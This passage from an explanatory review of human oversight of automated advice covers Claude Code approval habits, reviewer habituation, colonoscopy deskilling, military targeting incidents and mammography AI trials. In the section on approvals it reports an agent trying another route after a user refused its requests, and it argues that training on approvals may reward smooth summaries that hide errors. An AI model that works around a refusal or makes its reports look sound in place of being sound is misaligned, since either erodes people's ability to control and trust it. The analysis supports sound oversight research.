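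Many users stop reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the approval prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. About 43% have approved whole programming languages in advance, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. Each click is a deliberate choice, but over many clicks users can hand over far more authority than they decided to give at any one time, which is automation creep. Anthropic's switch to an automated check was not automation creep, because the company announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would use the check by default from 14 August. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

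### How approval changes with experience

New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising.

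That may be right, but people who no longer receive prompts can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would increase somewhat even if people paid no more attention. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions show that people are following the work, but not that they would notice a dangerous command in time to stop it. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

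*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pieces of code that AI agents submitted to open-source projects. Between the earlier and later parts of each reviewer's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

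Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents more would still have inspected the code as thoroughly as before. But reviewers would also have less to comment on if the agents' code had improved. The agents received updates during the seven months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the code got better.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or opening sensitive files. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference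 that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who did not (43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample does not represent developers in general, but the results are a reason to doubt that warning people about the risks will make them check more.

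Some approval prompts are almost impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Human review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports the paper collected about agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those 105, and uninformative prompts in 31.

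Refusing may not work either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent then tried another way of doing the task. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had meant to set. The agent had complied with each refusal, but a person has little power to stop an action if they must anticipate every way the agent could carry it out.

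### Errors that people should have caught

| Record | Approval | Does anyone know which outputs were wrong? | Test most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | About 95% of scores kept | Partly: later harm is known, but not whether officers could have foreseen it | Time, when officers are overworked |
| Polish profiling | More than 99% of profiles kept | No: there was no agreed correct profile | Power to refuse |
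| Cigna's PxDx | No published rate | Only where a patient appealed | Time: 1.2 seconds per refusal |
| Claude Code in ordinary use | 97% of prompts | No | Information, when prompts are opaque |
| Claude Code with paid testers | 86% of planted dangerous commands | Yes | Detection |

Only the last row shows how often people approved something they should have refused.

The remedy differs from case to case. With several minutes and the patient's file, Cigna's doctors might have reviewed each case instead of just signing. More time would have helped a Polish clerk much less, because the clerk expected trouble for changing a profile.

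### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 position paper on AI agents that the problem gets worse with use. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users tire and take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan says. Meanwhile, users' own skills fade, as Bainbridge warned. Developers may then use people's approvals to train the next model. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make errors harder to notice.

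The paper reviews other research and proposes remedies, but its main text contains no new measurements. Some steps in its argument are better supported than others. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits the claim about fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been more hurried from the start. The training loop is a reasonable hypothesis that the paper calls "potential". The research doesn't fully support the slogan, because much of the evidence on skill concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who only supervise it.

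Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests some adaptation, but researchers would have to plant errors to find out whether those users catch more mistakes.

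### Colonoscopy after months with AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the study could measure how the doctors did without it.

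In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove it.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study did not record how long doctors spent looking.

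The results with AI also give reason to doubt that it caused the drop. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because using it had weakened the doctors' unaided performance. A change in patients or workload would also explain why detection was lower both with and without AI. And three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. If AI did cause the drop, it seems more likely that the doctors paid less attention than that they forgot what an adenoma looks like.

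A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, AI raised the rate from 31.9% to 39.5%. After the AI was removed, their rate was 36.3%, which was not clearly different from the starting rate once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors.

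The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI use were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, while the Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69. But the Norwegian trial would have missed a decline limited to smaller growths. The Norwegian doctors also worked without AI for the whole final phase, whereas in Poland its availability varied from day to day, so doctors there may have kept the habit of relying on it even when it was off. If that explains the difference, occasional days without AI may not be enough to keep people alert.

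## Case reports: military warning and targeting systems

Armed forces publish almost no figures on how often staff approve or reject a system's advice. Most public evidence about these systems comes from single incidents, and the sources range from official inquiries to anonymous interviews.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the data, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

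A missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had only minutes. Staff watching the satellite's pictures could not see any missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, though it was too early for radar to rule out an attack. Petrov also thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the system was new and unproven. After about five minutes he reported a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

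Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but by Petrov's own account he phoned headquarters and said the system had malfunctioned. He had no authority to launch anything. His job was to advise the people who did, and nobody knows how they would have responded if he had told them the attack was real.

The story became public only in the 1990s and rests heavily on Petrov's memory. He later admitted that he had never been certain the alarm was false. His decision was right, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. The army reprimanded him for leaving the logbook blank during the alarm. He said he had a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other at the time.

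### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen.

On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

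Britain's Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the crew had followed their rules. However, the software's criteria for that type of missile were very broad, and the crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

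On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an officer ordering the launchers to be made ready, without meaning to fire, while the system was in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as the launchers were ready, so it was doing more than advising.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

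The task force also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. Suppose a system detects all nine missiles and mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew that always trusted the system would endanger friendly aircraft, even though the system identified 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly.

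These are the best-documented military cases, because investigators could question the crews and examine technical records. But the armed forces were investigating themselves, and much of the detail remains secret.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an investigation of Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war and that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp". One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to the magazine, the military had checked a sample of Lavender's results and found about 90% of them correct.

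If these figures are right, the human check caught very few of the system's mistakes. An officer taking 20 seconds per person could approve 180 people an hour, and the system would have marked about 18 of them wrongly. Confirming that they were men would expose hardly any of those errors, because a man with no connection to Hamas would pass.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the legal definition.

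Later reporting supports part of the magazine's account. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find Hamas members. He stressed that people made the decisions, but his description is hard to reconcile with the first part of the denial. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and turned to an unproven AI-based system to find more. The Washington Post reported that senior officers had argued over whether recommendations from such systems received enough scrutiny.

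None of this confirms the 20-second figure, which comes from one person, and the practice probably varied between units. There is strong evidence that Israel used AI to help identify people as targets. How carefully officers checked those identifications is still disputed, and the military has not released records that would settle the question.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

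A Special Operations Command analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was really carrying.

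US forces came close to acting on the report. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military planes were already in the air (one source said both). Shortly before the operation, officials checked the report more closely, discovered that the analyst had used AI and found the chatbot's mistake. They called off the boarding. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted.

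The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the department would not discuss specific intelligence reports but was committed to rigorous verification (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026).

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may describe the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer, but it fits the commanders less well because they apparently did not know that AI had produced the finding. They trusted what looked like an ordinary report from a colleague. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, also suggests that the familiar format made the analysis look conventional. Shanahan had warned about leaders in the nuclear field having this kind of false confidence in their information.

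A warning label might have prompted an earlier check. Until 5 June, a US rule required a warning on intelligence analysis based solely on AI, but the analyst could have argued that this report was not based *solely* on AI. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no joint guidelines for catching them.

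Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

### Maven and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children; other counts differ slightly. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, and US officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations.

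The evidence that the data was outdated is fairly strong. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. At least some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database.

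The AI's contribution is less certain. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff identify possible targets. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. The Pentagon says that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision in this case.

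These statements are compatible, since Maven could have recommended the school and left the decision to a commander. Even if Petraeus is right about who had formal authority, the commander may not have seen anything that could have exposed the mistake. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

The time available for review is also uncertain. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That interval doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many people worked in parallel and much of the planning came earlier. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review such material, but nobody has published how long they had for the school.

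Officials familiar with the inquiry blame a combination of old intelligence, misclassification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) adds staffing cuts, so the article's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, is an overstatement. Shanahan, who led the Maven project in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he also described targeting as a neglected career and said it was already hard to find people for it in 2017.

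Since the strike, the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts receive more publicly available information about civilian activity, and the military has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

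These changes address the right problem, since the database was wrong even though the playground was visible. But Maven still can't correct the military's main databases, so an error may persist there after the software has flagged it. A flag also helps only if somebody has time to investigate it. The military has not published any test of how many outdated targets the new version catches or how many false warnings it gives.

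Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the most important question is whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Without such checks, the military cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. An audit could at least establish what the commander at Minab knew.

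### The limits of case reports

Reporters are more likely to learn about a destroyed school than about a bad recommendation that a commander rejected. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to the same commentary. Nobody outside the military knows how many of its recommendations were wrong, how many of the wrong ones people rejected, or how many errors people would have made without it. These cases show that a failure can happen, but they can't establish how often.

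Some mistakes also remain hidden. The public learned about the ship only through leaks, and a wrongly chosen target in a remote area may never become known. The known cases could therefore make military AI look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

Anonymous sources may be the only people able to reveal such incidents, but readers can't judge their motives or how much they saw. Repetition can make their claims look better supported than they are. Dozens of outlets covered the Chinese ship, but nearly all relied on CNN's four sources. Much of the Minab coverage similarly goes back to Bloomberg.

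To protect themselves, commanders also have a reason to blame the software, and the company that made it has a reason to blame the database. AI's involvement in a disaster does not prove that AI caused it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed staff. To show that Maven made the Minab strike more likely, investigators would need to work out whether analysts using the same database without Maven would have chosen the school.

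### Why people stopped two of the errors

| Case | Time to decide | Evidence available to check the advice | What people did | Best public source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | About five minutes | Satellite pictures, radar, the small number of missiles | Reported a false alarm | Petrov's later interviews |
| Tornado | About one minute | An electronic query, which got no reply | Fired | Official inquiry |
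| Lavender | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Disputed | Approved most targets, according to the officers | Anonymous officers; the military denies it |
| Chinese ship | Unknown, but enough to launch aircraft | The intelligence behind the report | Cancelled the boarding | Four anonymous sources |
| Minab | Unknown | Satellite images that some analysts had understood | Struck the school | Officials describing an unpublished inquiry |

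Petrov and the officials in the ship case both had evidence beyond the conclusion they were checking. Petrov could ask why there were only five missiles, and the officials could go back to the intelligence that the chatbot had misread. The Patriot crew also had a second source, but the aircraft's silence seemed to confirm the software's mistaken conclusion.

Time helped, but five minutes was enough for Petrov. The perceived risk of waiting may matter more. Petrov could report a false alarm without disarming the Soviet Union, and the officials could delay a boarding, though they might lose track of a ship. The Patriot crew, however, believed a missile was about to hit them. Their rules and training made firing the obvious choice, although waiting would probably have saved the Tornado.

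Petrov also had reason to doubt the system because he had worked with it and knew how new it was, whereas the Patriot crews had learned to trust theirs. This fits the nuclear crisis experiment, in which people were much less likely to follow the AI after seeing it make one mistake. But an officer who distrusted every alarm would have done as well as Petrov that night and would also have dismissed the warning of a real attack.

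The number of decisions probably matters as well. A nuclear launch or a raid on a Chinese ship is extraordinary enough to make people check again. The school was one entry in a list of more than a thousand, and nothing about it suggested it deserved more attention than the others.

In Minab, some people detected the error years before the strike, but the commander who could have acted on it never learned of it, so a better reviewer at the last step might not have helped. The ship case nearly ended the same way, as officials discovered the mistake only after planes had taken off. Nobody has publicly explained what prompted them to check.

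## Mammography: one use of advisory AI studied by every method

In breast screening, unlike in war, researchers eventually count the mistakes. Radiologists examine X-ray images of the breast (mammograms), mostly from women without symptoms, and decide whom to recall for further tests. Those tests show which recalled women have cancer, and cancer registries later show which of the other women had it too. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening. Some interval cancers grew after the screening, but *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which 20% to 30% of them showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram when radiologists looked again.

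Researchers have therefore been able to study advisory software in mammography through clinic records, experiments with wrong advice and a very large randomised trial. The results seem to contradict each other. Older software did little good in practice, and wrong prompts mislead even experienced radiologists, yet screening with modern AI finds more cancers.

### How older CAD worked and spread

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a medical image. With the older systems, radiologists were supposed to form a view of the mammogram on their own, then switch on the marks, look again at each marked spot, and decide whether to recall the woman. A mark could prompt a recall, but radiologists were not supposed to dismiss something they had already found suspicious just because the software had not marked it.

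The software could only add a second look, so in principle this was about as safe as advice can be. But nothing forced the radiologist to do the first look thoroughly. A radiologist who expects the software to point out tiny specks of calcium, which can be an early sign of cancer, has less reason to look for them.

The FDA first approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and by 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, was paying for it. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of US mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

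*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers at prior negative screening mammograms* describes a 2003 experiment in which CAD software marked an average of 2.8 spots per case. It marked something in 82% of the cases without cancer, and it marked the right place in only 16 of the 31 cases with cancer. The 19 radiologists still found more of the cancers with its help, 42.1% compared with 32.2% without it, but they also recalled more of the healthy cases, 23.9% compared with 16.9%.

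About one in four cases in that experiment had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in real screening. At the same rate of marking, a radiologist in real screening would see about 560 marks for every woman with cancer. Doctors who receive that many false medication alerts learn to dismiss them, and radiologists had the same reason to dismiss the marks.

### What the registries showed

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, a large study of CAD in ordinary practice. They used records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three US states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities introduced CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare the same places before and after.

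| Facilities that introduced CAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recalls | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The biopsy rate also rose by about 20%. The changes in sensitivity and cancers found could easily be due to chance, unlike the fall in specificity. Per 10,000 mammograms, radiologists recalled about 310 more women and found less than one extra cancer.

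Seven facilities is a small sample, and their radiologists were new to the software. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues still expected CAD to become increasingly important if its designers dealt with some neglected problems.

A later study covered more facilities and used digital images instead of film. Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists recalled about 8.5% of women without cancer either way, so the study did not find the extra recalls that Fenton and colleagues saw. Radiologists may have learned by then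 to ignore most of the marks, though the study didn't test that.

The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports that CAD helped radiologists find more ductal carcinoma in situ, a condition in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have caused harm. Detection of invasive cancers did not change. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) concluded that CAD raised costs without benefiting patients.

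Clinics that buy CAD may employ different radiologists from clinics that do not, so Lehman and colleagues looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without it. These radiologists found 89.6% of cancers without CAD and 83.3% with it. After adjustment, their odds of finding a cancer with CAD were 0.53 times their odds without it, with a confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.97. The comparison removes differences in skill between people, but a radiologist who used CAD at one clinic and not at another may have seen different patients at each. The interval is also wide, and its upper end would mean almost no harm, but these figures show little if any sign of a benefit.

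### Experiments with misleading prompts

Experiments in Britain suggested how software that can only add a second look could still reduce sensitivity. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had 20 readers judge 60 cases with CAD. Half the cases had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers on which the software had failed. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without CAD and found more of the cancers. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Readers seem to have taken the missing mark as evidence that there was no cancer, which is an omission error.

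The average effect of CAD can hide this. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers had judged the same cases with and without CAD. With CAD, the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy cases found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. Six readers are too few to estimate the size of that loss reliably, but it makes sense that the best readers would lose most by deferring to software that was worse than they were on hard cases.

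The problem persists with modern AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it.

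They also paused on slightly fewer spots per second in those cases, 0.44 with the AI compared with 0.47 without it. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (2025) reports a benefit of the same habit. With AI, radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. Shifting attention this way is efficient if the AI has marked the cancer.

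Wrong marks did less damage than missing ones. In the 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the specificity of Taib and colleagues' readers rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The system attached a score to each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In one healthy case shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI's three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had flagged something in that case without the AI, but only two did so with it.

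Readers are easier to mislead when the software names an answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), whose main result appeared earlier, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned each mammogram to a category on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested the right category for all ten practice cases and then the wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

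| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a manager who saw only those cases could not have told which radiologists could catch an error. But nobody in the experiment read mammograms without advice, and the radiologists would probably have made some of the mistakes in the last column anyway, since neighbouring categories are easy to confuse.

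Explanations may help radiologists resist wrong AI advice. For *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) asked six radiologists to read 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI plus a heatmap of the areas behind its score. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without the heatmap and 17.8% with it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Reading the image first made little difference by itself; radiologists still switched to the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases.

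The benefit may be smaller at work. The radiologists saw the heatmaps only on their third reading of the same images, although the sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers also altered the AI's recommendation, presumably without altering its analysis of the image, so the heatmap would have come from the original analysis and could have contradicted the false recommendation. When an AI system makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same mistaken analysis. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

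### The MASAI trial in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this method with one in which AI supported the radiologists and determined how many of them read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of the two methods.

In the AI group, screening worked as follows:

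1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on suspicious areas, after first reading the images without them.
4. They had instructions to recall women in the highest 1% of risk, except for obvious false alarms.
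5. Radiologists made the final decision to recall a woman or not.

The software advised on recalls, but it controlled how much human attention each woman's scan received. In Lång and colleagues' report on the first 80,000 women, 92% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. Nobody had to approve each assignment. Wendie Berg, a US radiologist, described the arrangement to Diagnostic Imaging (2026) as "replacing a human double reader".

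The designers also used automation bias on purpose. Lång and colleagues write that they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women and a high score to make them less likely to miss cancer. This is risky if the score is wrong, because a cancer with a low score is read by only one radiologist, who sees a reassuring number. If the score is 7 or below, that radiologist also sees no AI marks on the images.

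The gamble seems to have paid off. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the results for the whole trial:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
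| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, because these are the ones that screening failed to find. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the arrangement met that standard. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction as a finding. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38, compared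 with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43, compared with 59), but those numbers are small too.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The researchers divided the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the other. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have contained about the same number of cancers. But doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group, because screening found 76 more and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, so the women benefited from AI finding them earlier. Others may never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Chance could also account for some. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, and the additional in situ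 cancers did not include more of the lowest grade, which is mildly reassuring. Later rounds of screening should help to separate these explanations.

Radiologists used their power to refuse the software's advice. Among the first 80,000 women, the software placed 490 examinations in the highest-risk group. The radiologists had been told to recall these women unless the result was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 189 (39%), of whom 136 had cancer. The 301 decisions not to recall might have included mistakes.

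Lång and colleagues inferred from the unchanged false-positive rate that automation bias had not done harm. But that rate only reflects errors in which radiologists recalled healthy women because the AI flagged their mammograms. The later interval-cancer results are better evidence on whether radiologists missed cancers because the AI did not flag them. Some radiologists may have done so, but the results show that such misses, together with any caused by dropping the second reader, outweighed the benefits by a small margin at most.

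### PRAIM in Germany

German clinics used AI differently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in a project called PRAIM. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use an AI-supported viewer. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the viewer.

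The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations, a little over half of the total, as "normal". For the most suspicious ones it had a "safety net": if a radiologist judged one to be unsuspicious, an alert pointed to the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The alert appeared only after the radiologist had reached a decision, which makes the design similar to those that hide CAD marks until the reader asks for them.

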